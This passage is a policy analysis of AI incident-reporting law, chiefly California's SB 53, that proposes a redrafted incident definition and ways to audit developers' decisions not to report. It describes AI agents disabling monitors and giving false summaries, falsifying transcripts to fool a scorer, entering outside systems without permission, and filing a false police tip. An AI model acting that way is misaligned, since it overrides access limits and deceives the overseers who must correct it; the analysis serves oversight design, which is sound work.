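Companies still have some room to reclassify crashes, because they have to say which type of system was running. NHTSA acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that, under earlier versions of the order, companies reported driver assistance as automated driving and vice versa. Automated driving carries the stricter reporting duty, so a company trying to avoid reports would only mislabel it as driver assistance. Mistakes in both directions look more like confusion. Companies also differ in how much data their cars send back. A manufacturer whose cars transmit little may never hear about a crash unless the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. Tesla accounts for a large share of the reports partly because it has better data and so finds more crashes.

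There has been one clear case of deliberate misreporting under the order. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000, on top of a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. The definition required Cruise to report the crash, but the company still controlled the description. NHTSA could establish what happened because the car had recorded video.

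### The 2025 changes to the crash-reporting order

NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025, with effect from 16 June.

| Most serious outcome of the crash | Earlier rule | Current rule: driver assistance | Current rule: automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Airbag inflates | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
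| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report | 5 days |
| Minor property damage | Monthly for automated driving; no report for driver assistance | No report | Monthly if damage should exceed $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that companies had found the one-day deadline a heavy burden, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The agency expects the changes and companies' growing experience to cut reporting time from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year.

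The most disputed change exempted driver-assistance crashes in which a car is towed away but nobody is hurt and no airbag inflates. Manufacturers can now leave these crashes out without relabeling anything. Center for Auto Safety's *Revised Crash Reporting Rules Ease Burden on Tesla, Raise Safety Concerns* cites an analysis of 2,030 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla had reported since 2021, of which 240, or about 12%, would have been exempt under the new rule. NHTSA put the share at 8% of all reported crashes, according to Carrier Management (2025), which also notes that the towing column in the agency's database was mostly blank. Both percentages therefore depend on incomplete data. Consumer Reports complained that the agency had missed a chance to deal with under-reporting.

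These are projections from old reports, and the number of reports since the change does not show the expected fall. The Associated Press counted 1,040 driver-assistance crashes in the 12 months before the change. NHTSA now expects about 3,704 initial reports a year, which it says matches what it has received under the new rule. The two counts are not quite comparable, since one crash can produce more than one report, and more cars now have these systems. That growth has probably hidden any effect of the narrower threshold.

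For automated driving, the reporting threshold remains low enough that outside researchers can decide afterwards which incidents count as serious. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) assembled 2,450 separate incidents from 2021 to 2026, many of them too minor for a police report. To compare them with crashes involving human drivers, the study set its own severity cut-offs and accepted a difference only if it held under both of its tests.

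AI developers could record some facts in the same way, such as whether a monitor was running or when an agent sent a command. But a car crash has an obvious moment of impact from which to count back 30 seconds, while the harm from an AI failure may come months later or not at all. NHTSA also expects more than 9,500 reports and updates a year from about 110 companies, which is enough to spot a company with unusual figures, while California may get a handful.

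The order is clear partly because it covers only collisions. In 2026 NHTSA refused requests to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. It also refused to add independent verification, partly because that would delay reports. A robotaxi that runs a red light without hitting anything is not reportable under the order. The silent monitor would also have gone unreported under a rule like this one, because it involved no collision.

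## Writing definitions that depend less on the developer's label

NHTSA's crash-reporting order leaves carmakers little room to dispute whether a crash is reportable, because a car's log can show whether a driving system was on in the 30 seconds before it. SB 53's deception category depends on what a model was trying to do and on what its conduct shows about the risk of catastrophe, and no log records either. That category is also the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, so a legislature that wanted earlier warnings would probably start by rewriting it.

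A legislature could replace the category's wording, which Counsel Stack reproduces, with something like this:

> A frontier model causes a critical safety incident if, for any reason and whether or not harm results, it (A) disables, alters or bypasses one of its developer's controls or monitors when no person has told it to; (B) gives its developer a false account of whether a control or monitor was working; or (C) enters or changes a computer system without the permission of the system's operator. Parts (A) and (B) do not apply to behaviour that a test plan names in advance as what the test is meant to elicit. This exception ends once the test affects a system whose operator did not agree to take part. A developer that notices signs of such an incident and cannot rule it out within 72 hours must treat it as one.

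This text, which no legislator has proposed, illustrates how drafters could take decisions away from the developer, and the drawbacks of doing so.

### Events in place of motives

An engineer can check whether somebody edited a monitor's settings, and from which account, without deciding whether a model meant to deceive anyone. Parts (A) to (C) rely on facts like these. A company could still call the failure a hallucination, reward hacking or a permissions bug, but the label would no longer affect whether it had to report the failure. Part (B) depends on whether the model gave a false account of what happened, which the company can establish by comparing that account with the monitor's log.

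Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible criteria for escalating AI incidents and kept eight. The criteria they dropped include intent, how autonomous the system was, and whether the incident was new. They kept causation as the first step in their flow chart. That step uses confidence levels, so an assessor who thinks AI probably contributed can continue without proving it.

A list of events will miss whatever its drafters didn't think of. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts to fool an automated scorer, and none of the three parts clearly covers that. Drafters could widen part (B) to include any false account of the model's own actions, but Transluce found severe misreporting in about 2% of ordinary coding sessions, so the state would receive a great many reports of routine dishonesty. It would probably be better to keep the current deception category as a fallback alongside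 the list. The category would be as vague as it is now, but developers would need it less often.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The redraft applies "whether or not harm results" and does not mention catastrophe, so the developer no longer has to judge how serious the harm was or estimate the chance of mass death from one night's work on a data pipeline. The legislature could fix SB 53's weight-theft category the same way, by deleting "that results in death or bodily injury". The developer would then have to report stolen weights when it discovered the theft, even if no one had yet used them to cause harm.

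The World Health Organization's rules are the usual precedent. Countries must notify it of any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues put three events on a similar list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. They think reporting before harm is justified when three conditions hold together:

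- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm that follows.

Stolen weights fit this well, but the silent monitor does not, because one night's work on a data pipeline was unlikely to cause severe harm. However, Gomez and colleagues were deciding when governments need to coordinate internationally. Sending a confidential form to one state agency is a much smaller step, so a lower threshold seems reasonable. Gomez and colleagues also observe that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most AI hazards and have the least institutional incentive to report them, which is a good reason not to wait for outsiders to notice harm.

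Even without a harm requirement, people can disagree about how to label an incident. Gomez and colleagues list "loss of control" as grounds for immediate escalation. Their example of it is a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer, yet they rated that incident only as an alert. Other assessors might have read "loss of control" more broadly. A criterion such as "entered a computer system without permission" leaves less room for disagreement.

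Removing an injury requirement can also make a definition too broad. Without that requirement, SB 53's weight-theft category would cover any "unauthorized access" to a model's weights, including by an intern who opens the wrong folder because someone set its permissions incorrectly.

### Tests that reach other people's systems

METR reads SB 53's test exception narrowly, as covering only evaluations designed to elicit deception, while KQED read it as exempting OpenAI's entire hacking test. The redraft would settle most such disputes by relying on a test plan written beforehand. Deleting log entries would be exempt if the plan says the test is meant to find out whether the model will delete them, but not if it mentions only security holes.

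Part (C) needs no exception, because whoever runs a practice network has agreed to let the model attack it. The break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models would all have been reportable under part (C), whether the company blamed a misconfiguration or the model. Once a test reached an outside system, the developer would also have to report any monitors the model disabled on the way, even if the test plan included such attempts.

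Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip would still fall outside the definition. Anyone may fill in the Philadelphia police's form, so the model had permission to use it. A legislature that wanted to cover false witness statements would have to add them to the list.

Companies would also learn to write broad test plans. A plan that names "any strategy the model uses to complete the task" would exempt almost everything that happened inside the test environment. Regulators would have to require plans to name specific behaviours, and decide how much detail is enough.

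### Report first, classify later

SB 53's reporting section, also on Counsel Stack, requires the state's form to ask why an incident qualifies, so a developer has to finish its legal analysis before it can complete the form. The legislature could limit the first report to what happened, when, on which systems, and whether it is continuing. The developer would send its explanation of the cause and its classification later, perhaps after 30 days. The legislature could also require amended reports by replacing "may" with "shall".

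The redraft starts the 72-hour period at the first signs of an event, which removes most of the room for argument about when the company "discovered" it. The presumption also removes most of the incentive not to investigate, because a developer would have to report a puzzling event unless it investigated and ruled out a reportable incident.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed around 26 May that agents had reached the internet without permission. Under such a definition, a report would have been due by about 29 May, six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. On 4 July there were signs that someone had taken over the internal package store. OpenAI could hardly have ruled out that a model was responsible, so another report would have been due by 7 July, the day the company resumed its hacking tests.

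A report would have let someone outside the company ask what the agents were doing, but it might not have prevented anything. California had no power under SB 53 to stop the tests, and an official reading "possible compromise of a package store" might have been no more alarmed than OpenAI's own staff.

A presumption in favour of reporting will produce false alarms, so developers would need a way to withdraw a report. Withdrawal would again rely on the developer's judgement, but the state would at least see the event and the reasons for withdrawing the report.

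### What OpenAI and California have proposed

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after it disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

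Extending the Act to training would close a gap. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the computing threshold, so a developer could argue that a new model halfway through its first training run is not yet a frontier model.

OpenAI's description of a serious incident is much narrower than the redraft. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is useful, because it means that nobody has to suffer harm first. Otherwise, the description fits the Hugging Face break-in closely and leaves out a lot of similar failures:

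- The silent monitor would not count, because the monitor belonged to the developer.
- The forged credentials in OpenAI's own package store would not count by themselves, for the same reason.
- An agent that wiped a hospital's server without being able to read anything on it would not count, because it put no confidential information at risk.

OpenAI's proposed cybersecurity requirements might prevent some of these failures, but they would not require developers to report them to the state. Constantin also describes the request as a duty to monitor. Unless the legislature also changed the reporting definition, a developer could find what it was monitoring for and still not have to report it to California.

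Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend possible amendments. One would expand the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

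This gives drafters a sensible minimum test, which is whether a new definition covers the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. But "loss of control" is as open to argument as "deceptive techniques". In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to a misconfigured test. A company in that position could argue that its model followed its instructions, so nobody lost control. A definition built around known incidents may also fit the next one badly.

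The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The report recommends that California expand incident reporting, require independent testing at every stage of development, and take the power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement does not specify which additional events developers would have to report, or whether intent, harm and the test exception would still matter. Those details would largely determine how much reporting depends on the developer's label.

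Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). But California bills ordinarily take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so a new definition passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028. It could apply sooner if the bill had an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or took some other special route.

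The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published eight days before the state report, puts more weight on how California implements its existing law. It lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Some improvements may not need legislation. Cal OES, which runs the reporting portal, could probably invite short provisional reports, but only the legislature can require developers to send them.

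The United Kingdom may face the same drafting questions soon. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in how the country governs AI.

### The case against a broad definition

The most serious objection to the redraft is the number of reports it would require. Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening review in about 2% of coding sessions. If a developer's own staff run 100,000 agent sessions a day at that rate, and only a tenth of the severe cases meet part (A), the developer would have to file 200 reports a day. At two hours per report, that would take 50 people working full time, and California would need someone to read the reports. The real numbers could be much lower or higher, but the redraft as it stands would probably produce more reports than the state could handle.

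Too many reports can hide the important ones. This may be happening at the FDA, whose staff reportedly leave most reports outside the death category unread. Gomez and colleagues argue that continuous harms, such as chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, raise a related problem, because a criterion that is always met makes escalation meaningless and one that is never met leaves the harm unseen.

Part (C) would cause much less trouble. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four serious break-ins. Its milder October cases would add to that total, but a state office could handle reports on this scale.

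Critics of OpenAI's proposal have pointed to its cost for smaller companies. An expert cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Large companies may already have the systems and money to absorb such costs, while smaller competitors may not. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

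This is a better argument against mandatory monitoring and security than against reporting. A one-page report takes little work for a company that already has the logs. SB 53's computing threshold also excludes companies with small budgets. A frontier developer could still have little revenue and a three-person safety team, and it would find it hard to report within 72 hours.

Incident reports can be dangerous because a good account of how an agent got past a monitor also shows readers how to do it. A state database of such accounts would attract hackers. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records, and it requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect reports about internal use from unauthorised access and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. That requirement is in the provision on developers' risk summaries, so the legislature should extend it to every incident report.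 Keeping the first report short also helps, because the developer can say that a model disabled a monitor without explaining how. The state could ask to see the technical details on the developer's premises.

A wider duty might also discourage companies from looking for problems and recording them. A developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason to run fewer risky tests, avoid searching old transcripts, or keep its engineers from writing things down. Anthropic, for example, might not have searched for its break-ins if it had feared the consequences.

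The redraft only partly answers this. Its exception protects planned tests that stay inside their environment, which should cover most deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The presumption makes it harder to ignore a warning that somebody has seen, but it does not stop a company from avoiding warnings in the first place. A legislature could help by promising that the state would not use a promptly filed report against the company that filed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests similar safe harbours.

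### Different reports for different events

A government can still hear about minor events if it asks for less detailed and less frequent reports on them. NHTSA already accepts monthly reports of minor crashes, and the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines from two to 15 days depending on the harm. The redraft could also match its reporting requirements to the seriousness of the event.

| Event | Deadline | What the developer sends |
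|---|---|---|
| A model is inside an outside system without permission, or lives are at risk | 24 hours | What is happening, where, and whom the developer has warned |
| A model entered an outside system and has stopped, or disabled a monitor when it could reach model weights or outside systems | 72 hours, with a classification after 30 days | A short factual account, then the cause |
| Any other event under part (A) or (B) | Every three months | A count for each type, with a few typical examples |

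Large developers must already send California quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, so they could include the counts in those summaries. Reporting counts would also make it less useful to split one failure into 40 small tickets, because the state would see all 40 in the total.

Gomez and colleagues suggest a way to make such counts informative. Financial firms monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. Similarly, a developer that normally finds 30 disabled monitors a quarter should have to send a full report if it finds 300. This will take time to set up, because developers first have to agree on what they are counting and then collect enough data to establish a baseline. Without common categories, each company would in effect decide for itself what counts as normal.

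Drafters also need to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms. Its thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. The loss threshold is far below SB 53's $1 billion, and all three are far clearer than "serious". Companies would have a reason to end up just below them, as with any sharp threshold.

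Tiers still let the developer choose the label, and a developer will usually prefer the lower tier. But a wrong label has smaller consequences. If developers had to include examples with their counts, the state could look for misfiled events, as researchers did in the FDA's database.

### The silent monitor under the redraft

The mildest account of the silent monitor, in which a permissions error let a repair job switch off monitoring, would probably lead to no report under SB 53. Under the redraft, the same account describes a reportable event because the "repair job" was an agent built on a frontier model that switched off a monitor. The company therefore couldn't avoid a report by leaving out the eleven blocked attempts or the agent's working note. The false summary also meets part (B), whether the agent was lying or guessing.

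The vaguer ticket, "monitor outage after configuration change", leaves out who changed the configuration. If the engineer finds the six-hour gap on Monday morning, the company has until Thursday morning to rule out a model as the cause, and the log contains the agent's commands.

A lawyer who would rather not file still has some arguments. For example, if the engineer had told the agent to "do whatever it takes to get the pipeline running", the lawyer could argue that a person had told it to switch off the monitor. That is a poor reading of the instruction, but the dispute is at least about a written sentence that an outsider can read, rather than about what went on inside the model.

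The lawyer could also argue that the program was a debugging tool, not a "monitor". The legislature could respond by listing the controls that count, or by referring to those in the developer's published safety framework. Either would give companies a reason to describe fewer controls. A related flaw in part (A), which no wording will fully remove, is that a developer with no monitors can never have one disabled.

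The lawyer could exploit the tiers more easily than any other part of the definition. That night the agent could reach only one data pipeline, which puts the event in the quarterly count. But the same model also maintains the servers that hold the company's weights, so if the tier depends on everything the model can reach, the report is due in 72 hours. Under SB 53, the company could avoid reporting by describing the event narrowly. Under the tiered definition, it could only delay and shorten the report, and the drafters could prevent that by specifying that the model's widest permissions decide the tier. However, that rule would also put every trivial failure of a widely used model in the 72-hour group.

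All of this depends on the log still existing. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require reports but do not specify what evidence developers must keep. If the company routinely deletes its agents' commands after two days, and the engineer notices the gap on the third, nobody can show who edited the configuration file. Under the presumption, the company would still have to file a report, but it could report little more than that a monitor had stopped working.

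## Checking the developer's classification

If the company closes the silent monitor ticket as an outage and reports nothing to California, a better definition would make that decision easier to prove wrong. But someone outside the company would first have to learn about the decision, and SB 53 doesn't make anyone responsible for checking decisions not to report. Seven methods could help, and existing law contains some of them.

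| Method | California's SB 53 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Log of events judged not reportable | No | No; providers must document serious incidents, but not events they judged less serious |
| Outside audits of those judgements | No | No routine audits, but the Commission can demand documents |
| Keeping the model's records | No rule for agents' logs | At least six months for high-risk systems, once those rules apply; the Code of Practice asks for five years for documents about serious incidents |
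| Reports from the public | Yes, but the state need not read them | Yes, as complaints to national authorities |
| Protection for staff who report | Yes, mainly for certain employees | Yes, including contractors and former staff |
| Penalties for a wrong label | Up to $1 million for failing to report, large developers only | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for general-purpose models, including for negligence |
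| Protection for prompt reports in doubtful cases | No | No, though the Commission does not treat a report as an admission |

In the earlier cost model, a checking method can make discovery more likely, make the authority more likely to reject a milder label, or lower the cost of reporting.

### A log of the events nobody reported

A rule could require a developer to log each decision that a failure is not reportable. For the silent monitor, the entry would record what the agent did, which part of the definition the developer thought the failure did not meet, who decided, and when. The developer would keep the log and show it to an auditor or the state on request, so officials would not have to read every entry.

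The law would have to specify which events need a log entry. If it required entries for "possible critical safety incidents", an engineer who had already picked "monitoring outage" from a menu would not log the event. A factual test would work better, such as whether a control stopped working while a model was running.

With a log of the developer's classification decisions, an auditor could find reasons that contradict the evidence, such as "no sign of deception" entered for an incident in which the model wrote a working note about getting past the monitor. An auditor who found that the developer had decided against reporting in all 60 borderline cases would also have good reason to ask for the underlying records.

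The main weakness is that the company writes the log itself. The company can leave out events or paste the same vague reason into every entry, and its lawyers may soften the wording, as they already do with reports on cyberattacks. Requiring engineers to attach the original records would limit these problems.

The log mainly raises the chance that the authority rejects a milder label, because the company has to commit to a reason before it knows what other evidence will emerge. The log raises the chance of discovery only if someone outside the company reads it.

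Some developers may want to keep a log anyway. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a legal guide to SB 53, advises companies that detailed logs will help them demonstrate compliance. METR notes that the commitments in a large developer's published safety framework are legally binding, so a large developer that promised there to keep a log would have to do so.

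### Auditors who read a sample

An auditor could sample entries from the log, get the original records for each, and classify the event before looking at the developer's reason. The auditor would then compare the two classifications and ask about any differences.

Random sampling usually detects repeated misclassification more reliably than a single misclassified event. Suppose a log has 2,000 entries and 20 of them are misclassified. An auditor who reads 150 at random has about a 79% chance of finding at least one error. If the silent monitor is the only misclassified entry, the chance is 7.5%. The auditor would do better to read every entry in which a model switched off a control, perhaps 100 of them, and choose the other 50 at random.

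An auditor needs to search separately for events missing from the log. The auditor could draw a second sample from the engineers' ordinary tickets and interview the people who wrote them. Audits of workplace injury logs could miss unrecorded injuries, partly because some inspectors skipped interviews.

Sampling raises the chance of discovery, but a 7.5% chance of sampling each entry would be a weak deterrent by itself. It is far below the audit rate needed in Laube and Böhme's model when disclosure is expensive.

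An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and would have sent the results to the Attorney General, according to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed. Illinois kept its audit requirement. Its auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, state officials can read their reports, and developers must publish a summary. But the Illinois audits do not clearly cover individual decisions not to report.

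### What SB 813 and AB 1405 could add

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that could supply California with auditors. Neither requires any developer to hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public registry and, starting in January 2029, bars anyone from conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer's procedure for deciding which failures to report would seem to be one of them.

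SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. That expertise would help with the hardest part of SB 53's definition, which is deciding whether an event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the silent monitor example, an ordinary compliance auditor could check whether the company had followed its own procedure, but an IVO would be better placed to make that judgement about risk.

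If an auditor found an event that the company should have reported, AB 1405 would require the auditor to report it to the company, along with any other deficiencies and any important gaps in the auditor's access, but would not require a copy for the state. But a developer that had read the report could hardly claim that it had not yet discovered the incident, so SB 53's 15-day reporting period would probably start then at the latest.

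According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), IVOs must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, but the reports do not have to include what the IVOs found at any particular company.

The obvious objection is that developers will choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that calls too many events reportable may lose the client. The two laws deal with the crudest conflicts:

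- An IVO may charge market rates but cannot accept a fee that depends on its findings.
- A registered auditor cannot assess its own work, or assign someone who had a major role in the audited work as the client's employee during the previous 12 months.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with a client while auditing it.

An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could take a job with a developer immediately after auditing it. Fee rules also cannot fully remove an auditor's unconscious bias towards a paying client.

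A better remedy is to stop the developer from choosing its auditor. The state could assign auditors and pay them from a fund to which all large developers contribute. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic has proposed something similar, with government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer.

Finding enough auditors may be harder. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the current AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in delaying the bill, but they were probably right that common standards are missing. The two laws are largely meant to create those standards.

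Newsom's executive order requires California to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027 instead of January 2028, and to set up the auditor registry by December 2027 instead of January 2029. The order also raises the question of whether large developers should have IVOs working inside their labs. An IVO inside a lab could see the silent monitor ticket before a lawyer edited it, but it might also come to share the engineers' view of what is normal.

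The order separately asked whether IVOs should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. That list omits decisions not to report an incident. The Governor of California announced in November that the resulting report recommends mandatory third-party oversight. This oversight could cover decisions not to report if the legislature adds them to the auditors' duties.

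### Keeping the evidence

An auditor can test a label only if the records still exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep three kinds of information for investigators: activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools an agent used. For the silent monitor, these would include the agent's commands and working notes, its instructions and permissions, and the monitor's settings.

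Each record can rule out a different explanation. The instructions would show whether someone had told the agent to get round obstacles, and the permissions would show whether it had exploited a mistake. The working note would make the label "hallucination" much harder to defend. The developer should also keep a copy of the model so that researchers can rerun it from the same point with different evidence, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its own milder label.

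Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need organisational records, such as those showing who approved a change and how staff escalated a warning. These would show whether the word "outage" came from the engineer or someone who edited the ticket later.

California's AB 1405 requires an auditor to keep the documents behind its findings for at least ten years, but the state's SB 53 does not require a developer to keep the agent's log. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems may be too short for failures like these. Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in more than seven months after it happened, and under a six-month rule it could have deleted the transcript by then.

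Keeping everything for years would be expensive and would create a large store of customers' private conversations. A sensible compromise is to keep records of the company's own internal runs longer than customers' records, and to stop routine deletion as soon as an event enters the log. The company also needs to store the records where agents cannot edit them, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

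Keeping records makes the authority more likely to reject a milder classification, but it does little to help uncover misclassified incidents, because nobody looks through old records without a reason.

### Reports from victims and other companies

People outside the company can supply that reason. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A victim has no incentive to choose a milder label and often has its own logs, so its report is a good check on the developer's.

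SB 53 already lets the public report critical safety incidents, but the channel is weak. The reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's. The annual summary covers incidents that the office has reviewed, so a public report it never reviewed would not be counted.

The form also has to include the reasons the incident qualifies. A hospital administrator whose server has been wiped can describe what happened, but she cannot know whether the model was deceiving its developer, and she may not know who the developer is. Hugging Face couldn't identify the model at first either.

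California could fix much of this by accepting a plain account of the facts and requiring staff to read it. Staff would then look for a matching developer report. If they found none, they could send the times and network addresses to each large developer and ask it to search its records. A company that answered "no match" and later turned out to be responsible would find it hard to defend its original classification.

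Even a good reporting channel would miss many incidents. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted about its break-ins had noticed anything, and the Philadelphia police learned from Anthropic about the false murder tip. Competitors and cranks could also send false reports, which would take up staff time.

Outside reports make failures that affect other people more likely to be discovered, but they don't help uncover the case of the silent monitor, which affected nobody outside the company.

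### Reports from staff

An employee is often the only possible source of information about a failure that stays inside the company. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, depending on who they are, what they report and whom they tell.

According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Act protects all employees who report a violation of it, but only "covered employees" have protection when they report a catastrophic risk that does not involve a violation. Under the definition on FindLaw, these are the staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team probably qualifies, but an engineer who maintains data pipelines and happened to find the six-hour gap probably does not.

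That engineer therefore has to rely on the first level, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. But the company broke the law only if the event was reportable, and the definition is vague enough for lawyers to disagree about that. She does not have to be right, but the same vagueness that lets her employer stay quiet makes it legally risky for her to speak up. A clearer definition would reduce that risk.

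Even if she were covered, the second level would not help much. According to the text on FindLaw, the danger to the public must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold as in the reporting rules. One night's work on a data pipeline is unlikely to meet that test.

An employee's protection may also depend on who receives her report. The clause for covered employees names the Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company, but not the Office of Emergency Services, which runs the reporting portal. LawAI points out that California's general whistleblower law covers reports of legal violations to any government agency, so an employee who reported a violation through the portal should still be protected. But a covered employee might not be protected if she used the portal to report a danger that didn't involve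 a violation.

Other people have less protection or none:

- **Contractors.** The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) examined in July covered contractors as well as employees. By September, the committee's analysis mentioned only employees. Staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular could be the first to see a break-in.
- **Employees elsewhere.** LawAI notes that the protection applies only to people whose contracts are under California law, which would normally leave out a researcher in a London office.
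- **Auditors' staff.** AB 1405 protects them when they report that the auditor broke that Act's rules, but does not mention violations by the client. The general whistleblower law might help them.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The Act has some strengths. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee every month and show the reports to its directors at least every quarter, except to any director or officer whom the employee accuses. A director who has seen a report cannot easily claim later that the company never knew. Covered employees who suffer retaliation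 can sue for damages, a court order and their lawyers' fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

A compulsory log would make it easier to protect everyone else, because the law could cover anyone, including a contractor, who reports that an event is missing or that an entry leaves out important facts. The pipeline engineer could tell whether either had happened without a lawyer.

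Staff reports raise the chance of discovery. Suppose ten people know about an event and decide independently whether to speak up. If better protection raises each person's chance of speaking up from 2% to 5%, the chance that at least one does rises from 18% to 40%. With the earlier figures, reporting would then be cheaper than not reporting under the clearer definition, but not under the vague one.

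### Penalties for an unreasonable label

SB 53's fine for failing to report depends on the severity of the violation, but the Act has no separate penalty for careless classification. A legislature could add one for classifications that no reasonable assessor would have made. The authority would use the log entry and the records to work out what the company knew or could easily have checked at the time, then decide whether a reasonable assessor could have classified the incident the same way.

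A company that called the silent monitor a "permissions error" and left out the eleven blocked commands would fail this test. If the same company used the model only for data pipelines and recorded all the facts, its decision not to report would be defensible, even if the authority disagreed. The penalty would give companies a reason to record inconvenient facts, because a full entry would be their best defence.

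The authority would not have to prove bad faith. This matters because many of the people who choose milder labels believe they are accurate. A company that knew it would have to justify its classifications might assign them to someone other than a manager facing a release deadline.

After a disaster, earlier warnings look obvious, so an authority may wrongly find that a company's decision not to report was unreasonable. The authority should judge the decision on the records as they stood when the company made it. If the company deleted those records after the event was logged, the authority could presume that they would have supported a report.

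Raising California's fine from its current level would change the cost model only slightly. Requiring the company to justify its classification would matter more, because the authority would be more likely to reject a poorly supported one.

### Protecting prompt reports without giving immunity

A developer that is unsure how to classify an incident may worry that a report will be used against it. A safe harbour could protect the developer from state penalties for a late or mistaken classification if it sent a short factual report within, say, 72 hours of the first signs. The developer would lose this protection if it left out facts it knew or refused to answer questions.

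SB 53's reporting section contains no such promise. Adding one would lower the cost of reporting, but perhaps not by much, because most of that cost comes from legal fees, lost customers and possible lawsuits, which the promise would not affect.

Companies will therefore ask for more, and the protection could grow into immunity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a first version of the bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private organisation had certified. A later version dropped the immunity and only had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

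A safe harbour for reports should be similarly narrow. California is suing OpenAI under consumer protection and public nuisance laws. A safe harbour limited to SB 53 would not have blocked that case, but one covering every state law might have let OpenAI end it by filing a report. One compromise is to bar the state from using the report itself as evidence of wrongdoing, but let it prove the same facts from other records and let victims keep their right to sue.

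Some companies would also file a vague report about everything to be safe, so the protection should cover only the events and facts that the report describes.

### Secrecy and small agencies

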